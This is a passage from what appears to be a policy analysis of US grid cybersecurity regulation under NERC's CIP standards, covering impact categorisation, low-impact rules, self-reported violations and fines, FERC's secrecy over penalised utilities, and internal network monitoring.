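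If two of the four had their plants in another interconnection, the total would be 1,200 megawatts in each, and the control room could stay low impact. The intruder could still shut down all 2,400 megawatts, but the loss would be split evenly between the two interconnections.

### Mistakes, planning and legal exclusions

Some equipment goes without protection because its owner misunderstands the rules. According to Ampyx Cyber, the 2026 audits found solar, wind or battery plants in commercial operation before anyone had rated their computers. Some owners had not yet registered with NERC. Several whose plants came online in phases planned to wait for the last phase before looking at registration or CIP-002. NERC expects them to register as soon as the phases in commercial operation pass the size threshold. For most plants of this kind, that means more than 75 megavolt-amperes at a common connection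 of at least 100 kilovolts. One company operated above its threshold for more than a year before registering.

FERC attributed these delays to companies that misunderstood NERC's definition of commercial operation or did not know about it. The mistake let companies postpone compliance costs, but that does not show that anyone made it on purpose.

Other companies design their systems to stay below a threshold, and the rules allow some of this. For example, if one control system runs both 1,000-megawatt units at a 2,000-megawatt plant, it is medium impact because it exceeds the 1,500-megawatt threshold. The owner can instead give each unit its own system and keep the two separate, so that each stays below the threshold. FERC accepts this kind of separation within a plant. The owner then has fewer requirements to meet, but the threshold has also encouraged a safer design, because an intruder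 has to break into both systems to stop the whole plant.

The best evidence that companies deliberately split equipment in ways the rules do not allow comes from the 2024 audits. Some companies had divided one control centre into several, each below 1,500 megawatts, to reduce their compliance risk under the medium-impact rules. The supposed control centres shared a building and infrastructure and were separated only by electronic access controls. FERC rejected the division because NERC's definition of a control centre already covers "one or more facilities". If the parts share a backup system, for example, someone who compromises it may be able to affect all of them.

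These companies split their control centres to avoid the stricter rules, but that does not prove they knowingly broke them. FERC wrote that they "were not fully aware of the limitations" on splitting. A company that had seen others separate the units of a power plant could easily have thought it was allowed to do the same with a control centre. FERC does not say how many companies did this or how its staff established the motive. Earlier accounts of utilities replacing network cable or removing equipment to avoid the rules suggest that the motive is not new.

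Enforcement figures do not show how common the practice is. The number of violations that reached FERC under the CIP-002 requirement to categorise systems fell from 13 in 2017 to two in 2021, according to RTO Insider's *FERC's CIP Report Finds Fewer Issues Again*. Companies may have improved as they got used to version 5 of the standards. But FERC's auditors gave new advice on categorisation every year from 2019 to 2026 except 2022, so companies may also have been making errors that never became formal violations.

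A more direct test would be to count control centres by capacity. If 30 of them controlled between 1,400 and 1,499 megawatts and only five controlled between 1,500 and 1,599, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. The count would not show whether a company had built two independent control centres or divided a single room on paper, so auditors would still have to visit the sites close to the threshold and trace what they share.

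Finally, the rules don't cover some equipment, however honestly a company applies them. Congress excluded local distribution. In 2007, FERC narrowed coverage further by relying on NERC's definition of the bulk electric system instead of the statute's broader bulk-power system, to make clear which companies the standards covered. FERC and NERC could therefore extend the standards to some of the excluded equipment without a new law, but not to the distribution networks that worry Weiss and Alrich.

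### Why small sites matter together

Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact, and the grid could lose almost any one of them without much trouble. Grid planners can usually treat breakdowns as more or less independent, which makes several at once unlikely, but the danger is that someone could attack many systems at the same time.

If 20 low-impact solar plants of 100 megawatts each fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of being out of service in a given hour, the chance that five or more will be out together is about one in 730,000. But if all 20 let the same maintenance contractor log in remotely with the same password, a thief with that password could switch off all 2,000 megawatts. The chance of this is roughly the chance that he can steal the password and use it before anyone notices.

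An intruder can also use a low-impact site to reach larger systems if the site's network connects to a control centre. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) gives both dangers as reasons to strengthen the low-impact rules. A NERC review recommended stronger controls in October 2022. NERC submitted a new standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it on March 19, 2026.

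CIP-003-11 adds three kinds of protection for low-impact systems with outside connections. Companies must authenticate remote users, protect passwords and similar information as they cross a network, and detect malicious communications to or between their sites. Earlier detection rules covered only vendors' remote access. In the example of the 20 solar plants, the new controls would make it harder to intercept the contractor's password and easier to notice a thief using it. They might not stop a thief who tricked an employee into revealing the password and then logged in normally.

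Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that a company might detect an intruder but respond too weakly. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon as evidence that intruders persist when nobody responds. Ravnitzky wanted deadlines for responding and a requirement to separate networks so that an intruder could not move easily between them. NERC and the utility associations supported the standard as written.

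FERC replied that companies with low-impact systems must already have incident response plans, and that NERC intended to develop guidance on improving them. FERC encouraged NERC to include recommended response times. This reply answers only part of the objection, because auditors cannot enforce guidance and the standard sets no general deadline for removing an intruder. FERC also declined to order a new study of threats to low-impact systems, because NERC was already examining them in its plans for future standards.

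FERC's order took effect on May 26, 2026, but the deadline for utilities to have the new protections in place may be different. A separate implementation plan, which FERC approved with the standard, sets that deadline.

FERC also approved CIP-002-8, with a revised definition of a control centre, in an order dated March 19, 2026. T&D World reports that the change should help companies identify risks and protect their most important equipment. A clearer definition could prevent some of the errors auditors found in 2024 and 2026, because the errors in both years concerned what counts as a single control centre. In the case of the four operators, it will help only if auditors look at everything controlled from the room, rather than at each company's share.

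### The case for unequal protection

A company could respond to attacks on many small sites by protecting every site equally, but this would spread its money thinly. With $1 million for a control centre and 100 small sites, it could spend about $9,900 on each. The control centre would get no more than a remote substation, even though it might be able to shut down all the other sites.

The new low-impact rules are much cheaper to follow than the nine core standards that apply mainly to more important systems. FERC estimates that CIP-003-11 will cost each of 406 small companies $33,938, a total it does not consider significant. That includes $14,938 for 154 hours of paperwork over three years. For the nine core standards, FERC estimated 2,400 hours per company each year, which would cost about $233,000 at the $97 an hour it uses for CIP-003-11.

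Such a cost could make the grid harder to restore after a blackout. Some power plants can start without outside electricity, and operators use them to restart others. A small hydroelectric plant might, for example, earn $100,000 a year for keeping this ability. If stricter rules cost its owner $233,000 a year, the owner would do better to give up the service, or might close the plant if it earned little else. The estimate of 2,400 hours probably overstates the burden for such a small plant, and regulators could let it charge more for the service. But the owner's choice would still depend on whether the extra payment arrived before the extra costs.

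This argument is weaker against rules for something the small sites share, such as a contractor's remote access. The contractor could face stricter rules for that access while the 20 solar plants remained low impact. CIP-002 can already have this effect when a contractor operates plants from a shared control centre. A contractor that only maintains them remotely may not have a control centre under NERC's definition, even if someone with its password could switch off all 20.

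## Self-reported violations, light handling and fines

Companies self-report most of the violations that NERC learns about. Regional Entities rate the risk of each violation and close the large majority without a fine. Supporters think this encourages companies to look for their mistakes and admit them, while critics think it gives companies too little reason to avoid them.

### From discovery to closure

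*Cyber audits show compliance is up, but so is complacency* (Behr, 2017) reported a warning from ReliabilityFirst that the human resources department may be the only part of a company that records departures. If nobody tells the people who control access about a departure, the former employee can still get into protected systems. A utility would violate the access rules in CIP-004 if, for example, an engineer's badge and password still worked twelve days after she resigned.

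The utility might catch the mistake itself, for example by comparing a list of people who have left with a list of working badges every month. It would then normally send its Regional Entity a self-report describing the mistake and how the utility is responding. If the utility misses the mistake, an auditor may find it by picking the engineer's name from the personnel list.

Under NERC's Rules of Procedure, a Regional Entity can let a company self-log minimal-risk violations after formally reviewing the company's internal controls. For each violation, the company describes the lapse and the fix, and makes the first assessment of the risk. The Regional Entity reviews the log periodically and normally closes the entries without a penalty.

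The Regional Entity rates the risk of a violation as minimal, moderate or serious. If the engineer left on good terms and never tried to use her badge again, the risk would probably be minimal. It would be higher if the utility had dismissed her for misconduct, or if the same gap had left 40 former employees with access. The utility can switch off a badge in minutes, but it also has to prevent a repeat, perhaps by having the human resources software alert the security desk.

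There are four main ways to close a confirmed violation.

| Outcome | Usual risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal | The company fixes the problem and pays no penalty |
| Find, fix, track and report | Minimal or moderate | The company fixes the problem and pays no penalty |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Mostly moderate | NERC files a short entry with FERC, with any fine |
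| Full notice of penalty | Mostly serious, or many violations together | NERC files a detailed account with FERC, with any fine |

FERC first approved find, fix, track and report in 2012 and compliance exceptions in 2015. According to NERC, the regions have used both increasingly often since then.

NERC and FERC staff check a sample of these lighter outcomes every year. For fiscal year 2024, NERC asked the regions for the evidence behind the sampled cases and examined it in the first half of 2025. NERC was also reviewing the self-logging programme and whether the regions screen new reports and close cases consistently. RTO Insider's *Compliance Exception (CE)* quotes NERC's conclusion that the two lighter programmes "are meeting the commission's expectations".

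NERC helped design these programmes, so its approval of them is not independent, although FERC's part in the review helps. The staff draw the annual sample from cases the regions have already handled, so it can reveal that a region called a serious violation minimal, but not that a company never reported one.

### What the latest figures count

NERC and the regions received 863 reports of possible violations in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. The figure covers all of NERC's reliability standards, including those on equipment ratings and maintenance. Companies found nearly 80% of the 863 through their own checks.

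Less than 10% of the cases that the regions processed in the same six months posed a moderate or serious risk. The rest posed a minimal risk, the level for which compliance exceptions exist. This percentage and the previous one cover different groups of violations, because some of the cases processed in early 2025 had reached the regions in earlier years.

The security standards account for a large share of the reports. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026), citing NERC's annual report, attributes more than 800 violations in 2025 to five CIP standards. The most-reported standard outside security had 89. If the second half of the year brought as many reports as the first, those five CIP standards made up at least 46% of the total. The backlog of open cases fell by nearly 50% over the year.

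In the first half of 2025, companies most often violated CIP-007 (patches, passwords and logs), CIP-010 (configuration changes) and CIP-004 (staff training and access). NERC expects many violations of these standards because they govern tasks companies do very often. Similarly, 17 of the 22 practitioners whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed attributed violations of CIP-005, CIP-007 and CIP-010 to the continual work these standards demand on tight deadlines.

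Raw counts can therefore mislead. A utility that completes 99.9% of its patch checks can still have ten potential violations a year. If it forgets its only required recovery plan test, it has one violation but a failure rate of 100%, so the counts make patching look like the bigger problem. However, CIP-007 also had the most moderate-risk cases of any CIP standard in those six months, so some of its violations were not harmless.

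NERC has also begun to record why violations happen, and by August 2025 it had causes for 1,800 cases. More than 40% fell into two categories: ineffective preventive controls, and missing or deficient policies or procedures. The first category is not very informative, since almost any violation shows that preventive controls were ineffective.

Companies seem to fix problems fairly quickly once they report them. Over the last five years, about 80% of completed fixes took no more than six months from the report. This figure leaves out unfinished fixes. If companies had reported 100 violations and finished fixing 50, including 40 within six months, the figure would be 80%, even though they had fixed only 40 of the 100 in that time.

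The six months also start when the company reports the violation, which may be long after it began. But a fix includes steps to prevent a repeat, so the immediate danger may end well before the fix is complete. In the engineer's case, the utility might switch off her badge the day it discovered the mistake and spend the next five months connecting two software systems.

### More reports or more violations

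In April 2017, ReliabilityFirst gave a rare public account of CIP violations in its region, which has 230 companies in the Mid-Atlantic and around the Great Lakes. Behr reported the figures.

| | Earlier figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported violations | 108 | 153 |
| Violations found by auditors | 12 | 32 |
| Days before a company reported a violation or auditors found it | 221 | 104 |
| Severe violations | 19 | 0 |

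The earlier figure for severe violations is from 2012. The other comparisons probably start in the same year, though Behr's article does not say so.

Jason Blake, ReliabilityFirst's general counsel, saw a "maturation" in these results. Companies were reporting more, violations were found in half the time, and the severe ones had disappeared. But auditors' findings grew faster than self-reports, so the share of violations found by auditors rose from 10% to 17%. If companies had simply become better at catching their own mistakes, auditors should have found fewer.

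Blake's explanation was that the 2016 audits covered version 5, a complex new set of rules. That is plausible, because people make mistakes with new rules and auditors check compliance with them closely. But the new rules could also partly explain the shorter duration, because nobody can violate a requirement for longer than it has been in force.

The totals also depend on which companies the auditors visit. In 2014, two companies accounted for 92 of the 117 audit violations in the region. Most companies go years between audits, so comparing two single years gives weak evidence of a trend.

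ReliabilityFirst acknowledged that a high violation count could mean that companies detect violations well or that they prevent them badly. NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign of good detection. Alrich told Behr that he saw no correlation between the number of violations and the quality of a company's security. A low count could mean that staff don't understand the rules well enough to notice when they break them. If regulators took a high count as proof of good detection and a low count as proof of good compliance, they could never use the count to identify a problem.

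Recent figures from the western region are just as hard to interpret. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* reports that companies have filed more and more self-reports about security plans for low-impact systems since the requirements took effect in 2020. Most of the violations involve poor physical security or inadequate precautions with temporary equipment. WECC has focused its monitoring on this area, which may have prompted some companies to check their sites and report what they found.

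WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) lists other influences on self-reporting, including both new versions of standards and problems that affect several related companies. For instance, if a parent company writes one faulty procedure for ten subsidiaries, the region could receive ten reports about a single mistake.

The share of violations that companies find themselves is also hard to interpret. Suppose two utilities each commit 100 violations. The first finds 80 itself, and auditors find the other 20. The second finds only 28, and auditors find seven of the remaining 72. Both utilities found 80% of their known violations, but nobody has found 65 of the second utility's violations.

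The auditors' results would help tell the two apart if the regions published how many items they examined. Suppose auditors checked 500 randomly chosen access records at each utility, and the first utility had missed violations in one of them while the second had missed violations in 25. That would be good evidence that the second utility's checks were worse, however many violations it had self-reported.

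### The $10 million fine

In January 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations of CIP and other security rules between 2015 and 2018. The fine was more than triple NERC's previous one. The Wall Street Journal named the company as Duke Energy, according to *Three Key Ways to Ensure NERC Compliance*, a blog post by the security software company Tenable.

The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, or roughly 5% of what the law now allows for one violation on one day. The average is a poor guide to any single violation, because a forgotten signature and an unprotected control centre would each count as one. A consultant who had also worked at a utility told Sahin and colleagues that the company had claimed to be doing something the rules required when it was not. He called this "gross negligence", which is his description, not a finding by NERC.

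If he is right, the case shows a weakness in any system that relies on companies to describe their own compliance. A company won't report a missed task if it wrongly believes its staff are doing it, or if it knows they aren't and conceals it. An auditor can discover the problem only by checking what the company says against its equipment or detailed records.

Other fines have been much smaller. Behr reported that an unnamed West Coast utility was fined $1.1 million in 2016 for a series of violations. Outside cybersecurity, Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 in a settlement, according to RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6*, a news page about a standard for protective relays.

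A $10 million fine equals about four and a half hours of revenue for a utility that takes in $20 billion a year, but more than ten weeks of revenue for one that takes in $50 million. Seven of the 22 practitioners said the effect of a penalty varies with a company's size and resources, and one consultant thought small companies may care "a little bit more" than those with more money.

A publicly owned utility has no shareholders to bear a fine, so its customers or the city may end up paying, or the utility may have less to spend on security. One practitioner told Sahin and colleagues that municipal utilities operate mainly as non-profits and contribute significantly to their cities' budgets.

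### Forgiveness and deterrence

Light handling makes it cheaper for a utility to report its own violations. Suppose reporting a minor violation would take $20,000 of staff time, and auditors would have a one in ten chance of discovering it if the utility fixed it quietly. On cost alone, the utility would stay silent unless it expected discovery to cost more than $200,000, well above the average of $79,000 per violation in the 2019 case.

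If a simpler process cut the cost of reporting to $5,000, the utility would report any violation that it expected to cost more than $50,000 if discovered. In this example, simplifying the process would encourage reporting just as much as quadrupling fines. Real companies have other reasons to report, such as conscience, the risk that an employee will speak up, and the much worse trouble they could face if a regulator proved they had hidden a violation.

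Forgiveness may matter even more for violations the company has not yet found, because fines could discourage it from looking. A monthly check for former employees who still have working badges costs money and turns up violations, and if each one led to a fine, a manager would have a reason to stop checking. Ladendorff describes compliance staff who cancelled an exercise because it might reveal a violation. A consultant told Sahin and colleagues that punishing small things "breaks the trust" between companies and auditors.

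Higher fines could also distort what utilities spend on security. Alrich's complaint that compliance displaces other security work applies here, because utilities spend first where they could be fined. As an example, he told Behr in 2017 that CIP did not mention phishing at all, though most major attacks began with it. On this view, a bigger fine for late patch checks would draw still more money away from defences that no rule requires.

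The argument for severe penalties is that without them, a utility can save money by repeating a violation and reporting it promptly instead of preventing it. Suppose the utility in the example could spend $300,000 on new software that removes people's access when they leave. If it now fails to remove access three times a year, and each failure costs $5,000 to report and leads to no fine, the software would take 20 years to pay for itself.

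NERC has two safeguards against companies that find it cheaper to report violations than to prevent them. A company must take steps to prevent a repeat, and if it breaks the same rule again for a similar reason, it can face a larger penalty or a heavier form of enforcement. NERC reports that earlier, similar violations led to tougher treatment in less than 16% of moderate and serious cases over the last five years. This suggests that few companies repeat their worse violations, or that the regions seldom punish them for it. The figure also excludes minimal-risk cases, where companies that prefer reporting to prevention would be most likely to appear.

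The minimal-risk label is also questionable, because an intruder can combine weaknesses that each pose little risk alone. Light handling is safer if someone at the Regional Entity regularly reads all of a company's minor violations together.

Seventeen of the 22 practitioners told Sahin and colleagues that financial penalties are essential to make companies comply. Twelve said the penalties do not deter enough, so at least seven said both. The support for fines is notable because most of the 22 had implemented the standards, and their employers or clients would have to pay them.

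Many practitioners also wanted rewards. Auditors can record a "positive observation" when a company does more than the rules require, but 12 practitioners said this has little value unless it brings the company a tangible benefit. One who had implemented and drafted standards said incentives for good performance would allow utilities to go beyond the standards. One such incentive would be longer gaps between audits for companies with good records.

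A regulator can be lenient when companies report their own violations and severe when they hide them, but this works only if auditors find enough hidden violations to make silence risky. In the example above, if the chance of discovery fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, even reporting a violation for $5,000 would cost more than silence unless the utility expected discovery to cost at least $500,000.

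NERC and the regions could test part of this with records they already hold. They could compare the number of unreported violations that auditors find at companies that self-log and at companies of similar size and equipment that do not. Fewer unreported violations at the self-logging companies would suggest that light handling goes with better detection. But the regions choose companies for self-logging because they have good controls, so a fair test would also need each company's results from before it started self-logging.

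A fine can also influence companies that did nothing wrong. The consultant who described the 2019 case to Sahin and colleagues knew which company had paid the $10 million fine. He did not know whether the amount was too much or too little, but said it "definitely got the industry's attention".

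## Whether penalised utilities should be named

FERC and NERC keep the names of companies that break the CIP standards secret, and in 2020 they also stopped publishing descriptions of individual violations. Supporters of the policy say publishing the names would help attackers choose targets. Opponents say secrecy mainly spares companies embarrassment.

### What the public could see

*Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (Mabee, 2025) states that NERC stopped naming violators in its notices of penalty in July 2010, under pressure from the industry. For about ten years after that, NERC filed a confidential version of each notice about a security violation, with the company's name and full details, and a public version that left out the name and some of the details. It generally filed notices about other violations, such as poor tree trimming, entirely in public.

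The public version of a penalty notice could be detailed even without the company's name. In a notice from July 6, 2010, NERC described a company that had left badges working too long for nine people who no longer needed access. The software that passed departures from the personnel records to the badge system had failed twice, once for more than four months. NERC also listed the company's repairs and its $5,000 fine.

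| Period | Name | Description of the violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | Public, by Mabee's account | Public | Public |
| July 2010 to September 2020 | Secret, unless FERC released it on request | Public, with some details removed | Public |
| Since September 2020 | Secret | Secret | Secret |

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have confirmed the Wall Street Journal's report that Duke Energy paid the $10 million fine of 2019. Months after the fine, in what appears to be the same case, FERC commissioner Richard Glick still called the company "the URE" (unidentified registered entity) in *Commissioner Richard Glick Statement*. He agreed with the decision by FERC (2019) to let the penalty stand, and warned that naming a violator might reveal weaknesses in how it protected its equipment. People in the industry may know the names anyway, as one consultant interviewed by Sahin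 and colleagues did in this case.

### Mabee's lawsuit

Between December 2018 and August 2019, Mabee filed three requests covering the 253 penalty dockets he had counted. He filed them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. He first asked for the confidential notices, but agreed to accept the cover page of each public notice with the company's name added. He sued in November 2019, and FERC finished working through the dockets in January 2022.

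By Mabee's count, FERC gave him 141 names and refused 1,349, so it released a little over 9%. Mabee also says that FERC gave other people some of the names it refused him.

FERC's *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes how the agency decided whether to name a company. Staff assessed each company in each docket and withheld its name if they thought releasing it would help someone plan an attack. They considered what the public notice already revealed, whether the violation was administrative or technical, whether the company had fixed it and since passed an audit, and how much time had gone by. They also considered whether the notice mentioned vendors, or equipment that could not meet the standards.

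FERC relies on two exemptions. The first covers information that another law forbids agencies to release, and a 2015 law forbids the release of "critical electric infrastructure information". The second covers law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Mabee replies that a company's name is not infrastructure information, and that FERC said the same about facility names when it wrote its rules in 2016. He also argues that FERC cannot claim the law forbids disclosure when it releases some names and withholds others. FERC answers that a name counts as protected information only if it would help an attacker, which can be true of one company and not another.

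Mabee's best example compares two notices that NERC filed on the same day in 2010, both about the rules on staff training and access. FERC released the name of the company with the nine working badges. It refused to name the other, which had paid a $7,000 penalty because four people missed their annual training and one got into a control centre six weeks before anyone finished his background check. The second company's lapses don't look more useful to an attacker than the first's, and both companies had fixed their problems before NERC filed the notices.

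The comparison suggests that FERC was inconsistent, but other explanations are possible. FERC may have known something about the second company that was not in the public notice, such as a failed audit. It may also have released the first company's name by accident, since its letter to Mabee did not mention that company's docket. Mabee assumes instead that FERC left the docket out of the letter by mistake.

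The court does not appear to have ruled on whether FERC may keep the remaining names secret. In January 2024 FERC gave the judge ten sample notices to read in private, as she had ordered, and Mabee was still filing evidence a year later. A ruling for FERC would not settle whether secrecy is good policy. FERC argues that it only has to show a reasonable expectation of danger, and that a court should not second-guess it on whether secrecy does more harm than good.

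### A proposal for openness and its reversal

The requests also led the regulators to reconsider the policy. FERC said in a 2019 news release that it had received an "unprecedented number" of requests for the confidential parts of CIP notices since 2018. On August 27, 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a new format for the notices. According to Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Want to Disclose Names, Penalties for Cybersecurity Reliability Violations*, the public part would give the company's name, the standards it had violated and the penalty, while the staff would keep the more sensitive information confidential. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Issue Joint White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) adds that the change would not have applied to past cases, so it would not have given Mabee the names he wanted.

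He still praised the proposal in comments that Secure the Grid (2019) published, and offered his own alternative. Public Citizen (2019), which had intervened in at least six FERC cybersecurity proceedings within a year and a half, applauded the plan to publish names but wanted FERC to go further on other concerns. More surprisingly, the Department of Energy (2019), which had no obvious interest in embarrassing utilities, said it "generally supports" the new format.

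A year later, FERC and NERC staff reversed their position, which Morgan Lewis' *FERC and NERC Staff Change Course on Disclosure of CIP Violators* (2020) attributes to "significant pushback from the regulated community". Under the 2020 policy, filings about CIP violations are entirely confidential. FERC treats everything in them as critical infrastructure information and does not release it in response to information requests.

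The campaign to name penalised utilities therefore ended with the public knowing less than before. Outsiders could no longer read about the nine badges, even with the company's name removed, and another $10 million fine might never become public. No later policy appears to have replaced this one, so in 2026 outsiders must rely mostly on totals, such as the number of violations of each standard, and on FERC's anonymous lessons from audits.

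### What a name gives an attacker

FERC's most persuasive example is equipment that cannot be fixed. Some old devices accept only four-character passwords, and their owners can get an exception from the rule they cannot meet. Some public notices reveal these exceptions. An intruder making 1,000 guesses a second could try every four-character password on an ordinary keyboard in less than 23 hours. If FERC named the company, the intruder would know where to try them, even if the company had long since fixed the violation that led to the notice.

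FERC also says that a completed fix may not have worked, and that it can take time to find out. It adds that someone could collect notices about the same company over several years and work out where it tends to fail.

Mabee points out that attackers already have a better list in NERC's public register of 1,744 companies, which states what each one does, such as owning power plants or balancing supply and demand. The companies' own websites often give the locations of their sites. Keeping the names of penalised utilities secret therefore does not hide the important targets, but the register does not show which of them are weak.

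Suppose one utility in ten has a certain weakness, but three in ten of those recently penalised for it still have it because their fixes did not hold. An intruder who tried ten utilities would expect to find one with the weakness if he picked them at random from the register, and three if he picked them from a list of violators. After ten years of new equipment and further audits, the violators might be no weaker than other utilities, and the list would no longer help him. FERC's argument is therefore strong for recent technical violations and for those involving old equipment still in use, but weak for a violation such as four people missing a training course in 2009.

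FERC's brief cites no attack in which someone used a published notice. It relies on its experts' judgement and on an earlier case in which a court let the government withhold maps of the flooding a dam failure would cause. Mabee's declaration does not describe an attack on a company whose name FERC released, either. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that releasing names is harmless, because FERC chose to release the names it considered safest, and an intruder who had read a notice would leave no sign of that on the utility's network.

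The E-ISAC could check whether naming companies attracts attacks by comparing attempted intrusions at the companies FERC named with those at similar companies it did not name, before and after each release. If attempts rose more at the named companies, that would support FERC's case for withholding names. If they did not, that would justify releasing more names of the same kind, but not the names of companies with weak passwords they cannot change.

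### What secrecy hides

Most of the people who depend on a utility cannot find out whether it has been careless. Mabee says several utilities have asked to recover the cost of penalties from customers who did not know about the penalties. Investors cannot compare companies' records, and a state regulator may approve a utility's rates without learning of its violations.

Researchers cannot follow a company from one violation to the next because the published figures do not link one year's violators to the next year's. They cannot tell, for example, whether the two companies behind most of ReliabilityFirst's audit violations in 2014 had earlier violations or improved afterwards. Behr reported that FERC, the regulator, turned down several requests to discuss the audit process in 2016.

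NERC has also withheld the names of companies that broke rules unrelated to computers. Mabee lists four dockets from 2010 to 2012 in which companies had violated the tree-trimming standard. NERC would normally have published their names, but it left them out, apparently because the same notices covered CIP violations. An attacker gains little from learning that a utility let trees grow too close to its lines years ago, but the public has reason to care because overgrown trees helped start the 2003 blackout.

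Mabee also notes that other federal agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, name violators. The comparison would be stronger if he had shown that these agencies publish names in cybersecurity cases, where disclosing a violation may help an attacker.

It is harder to show that publicity would improve security. Robb of NERC agreed that fear of embarrassment is part of a company's incentive to comply. But that fear could also discourage self-reporting. A utility might not admit a minor lapse, even one that carried no fine, if the admission would put its name in the newspapers. FERC fairly objects that Mabee offered no evidence that disclosure encourages compliance, but FERC has not shown that secrecy does either.

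### Options short of full disclosure

FERC could wait to name a company until it has fixed the violation, it has passed a later audit of the same requirement, and a set number of years has gone by. FERC's staff already consider all three factors when they decide on a request for a name. According to Mabee, by January 2025 every violation in his lawsuit had been fixed for more than five years, and most for more than ten. A ten-year delay could therefore release many of the names FERC refused to release, with exceptions for companies that still use the equipment involved.

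FERC's rules already limit the protection of infrastructure information to five years unless someone renews it. The limit has little effect in practice, because FERC keeps treating the information as confidential until an official decides otherwise. FERC could instead publish a penalised utility's name after five years, unless the utility shows that the weakness remains. The delay would make the names less useful to customers and investors, but researchers could still use them to see which utilities repeat violations.

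FERC could name penalised utilities without giving technical details, as proposed in 2019. This would suit new violations better than old ones. Much of FERC's case against Mabee depends on the public notices, because anyone could match a name to a description that is already published. FERC no longer publishes descriptions of new violations, so a name and a fine would help an attacker much less. The number of the standard can also be a clue, since CIP-007 R2, for example, indicates a problem with patching, so FERC could leave it out and publish only the name, the fine and the level of risk. It could also name companies only for moderate and serious violations, so that they would have no more reason than now to hide minor ones.

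**Confidential access for state commissions.** The state commission that sets a utility's rates could see penalty records in confidence. For example, if a utility asked to charge customers $40 million for better security, the commission could check whether NERC had fined it for neglecting the same systems. It could also stop the utility from passing the fine on to customers. The 2015 law told FERC to set up a process for sharing infrastructure information voluntarily, which might provide a legal route. Each commission would need to be able to withhold the records from requests under its state's public-records laws. Commissions do not set the rates of many city-owned and cooperative utilities, so this arrangement would not cover them.

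NERC could give each company a permanent code, such as "Company 412", and again publish short descriptions of its violations under that code. Outsiders could then see whether the same company kept failing, and whether larger fines were followed by fewer violations, without knowing who it was. The risk is that if Company 412 were identified even once, as the press identified Duke from one large fine, anyone could look up the rest of its violations. NERC could reduce this risk by waiting a few years before publishing each entry and leaving out any weakness the company still has.

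## From guarding the perimeter to watching inside the network

A utility could have no violations and still fail to notice an intruder in its control network. No CIP standard will require it to monitor traffic there until October 2028. The standards now in force concentrate on keeping intruders out. FERC decided in 2023 that this was not enough, and NERC has since written two versions of a standard for internal monitoring.

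### The boundary and what lies behind it

CIP-005 requires a company to set up an electronic security perimeter around its networked high-impact and medium-impact systems. The perimeter is a logical boundary, so a control centre's servers may share a building with the payroll department, but traffic between the two can cross only at controlled access points, usually firewalls. The company writes rules for the traffic it allows in and out, records a reason for each rule, and blocks everything else.

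An engineer working from home must also connect to control-centre servers through an "intermediate system", a machine that stands between them and her laptop. She logs in to this machine over an encrypted connection, with more than one proof of identity, and works on the server from there, so a virus on her laptop has no direct route to the server.

CIP-007 hardens the computers inside the perimeter through rules on patches, malware, passwords and logs. It also requires utilities to close unneeded network ports. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the perimeter as "a first layer of defense for network-based attacks".

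### Intruders whom the boundary lets through

The design works best against outsiders with no right to enter. Someone with a stolen password can pass the access point by posing as its owner. Attackers can also break into a supplier whose staff already have remote access, or tamper with a supplier's software update, which the utility will install, perhaps to meet its patching deadline. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that the older standards left a gap because they treated vendors and users with authorised access as trustworthy.

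Much security software looks for signatures, which are patterns that match known malicious files or traffic. This works when an attacker reuses a virus that someone has already caught and analysed. It misses an intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses the same administrative tools as the utility's staff, because nothing the intruder does matches a signature. If the software treated those tools as malicious, it would also raise an alarm whenever the staff used them.

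The intruder's behaviour may still look odd. For example, an engineer's account might connect at three in the morning to a substation she has never worked on, from a computer she has never used. Internal network security monitoring looks for such unusual traffic between devices inside a protected network. In *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, Spangenberg, an engineer at the Midwest Reliability Organization, describes the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, in which malware tried to send false commands to field equipment. Spangenberg suggests checking that sensors would detect such commands coming from a computer that should not be sending them.

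This kind of monitoring suits control networks fairly well because their machines tend to repeat the same exchanges all day, while office workers keep visiting new websites. The best evidence FERC cites that it is needed is a break-in exercise by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's testers used one organisation's identity management system to reach other systems on its network, and they went undetected partly because the organisation monitored its network too little. FERC does not say whether the organisation was a utility.

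### FERC's two orders

FERC issued Order No. 887 on January 19, 2023, a little over two years after the discovery of the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers tampered with widely used software. FERC told NERC to require internal monitoring for all high-impact systems, and for medium-impact systems reachable from outside the perimeter through an ordinary two-way network connection. Companies would have to establish what normal traffic looks like, watch for unauthorised activity, and keep records that an intruder could not easily erase. For the remaining systems, FERC ordered only a feasibility study, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards*.

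NERC filed CIP-015-1 in June 2024, and FERC approved it in Order No. 907 on June 26, 2025. FERC expected the standard to add paperwork for about 400 of the 1,636 US companies subject to the CIP standards. It does not cover low-impact systems, although CIP-003-11 adds some detection for them.

FERC and NERC disagreed about how far the monitoring should reach. In 2023 FERC had asked for it throughout the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the phrase. NERC took this to mean the network inside the perimeter. FERC replied in 2024 that it had deliberately chosen the phrase to cover more, but it explained what it meant only in Order No. 907. As with "programmable", the standard was written before its key term had a settled meaning.

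FERC gave NERC twelve months to extend the standard to access-control systems outside the perimeter. Some of these systems check passwords or carry remote connections, and others control door locks. FERC ordered the extension because an attacker who takes over the machine that checks passwords may be able to enter the protected network as a trusted user.

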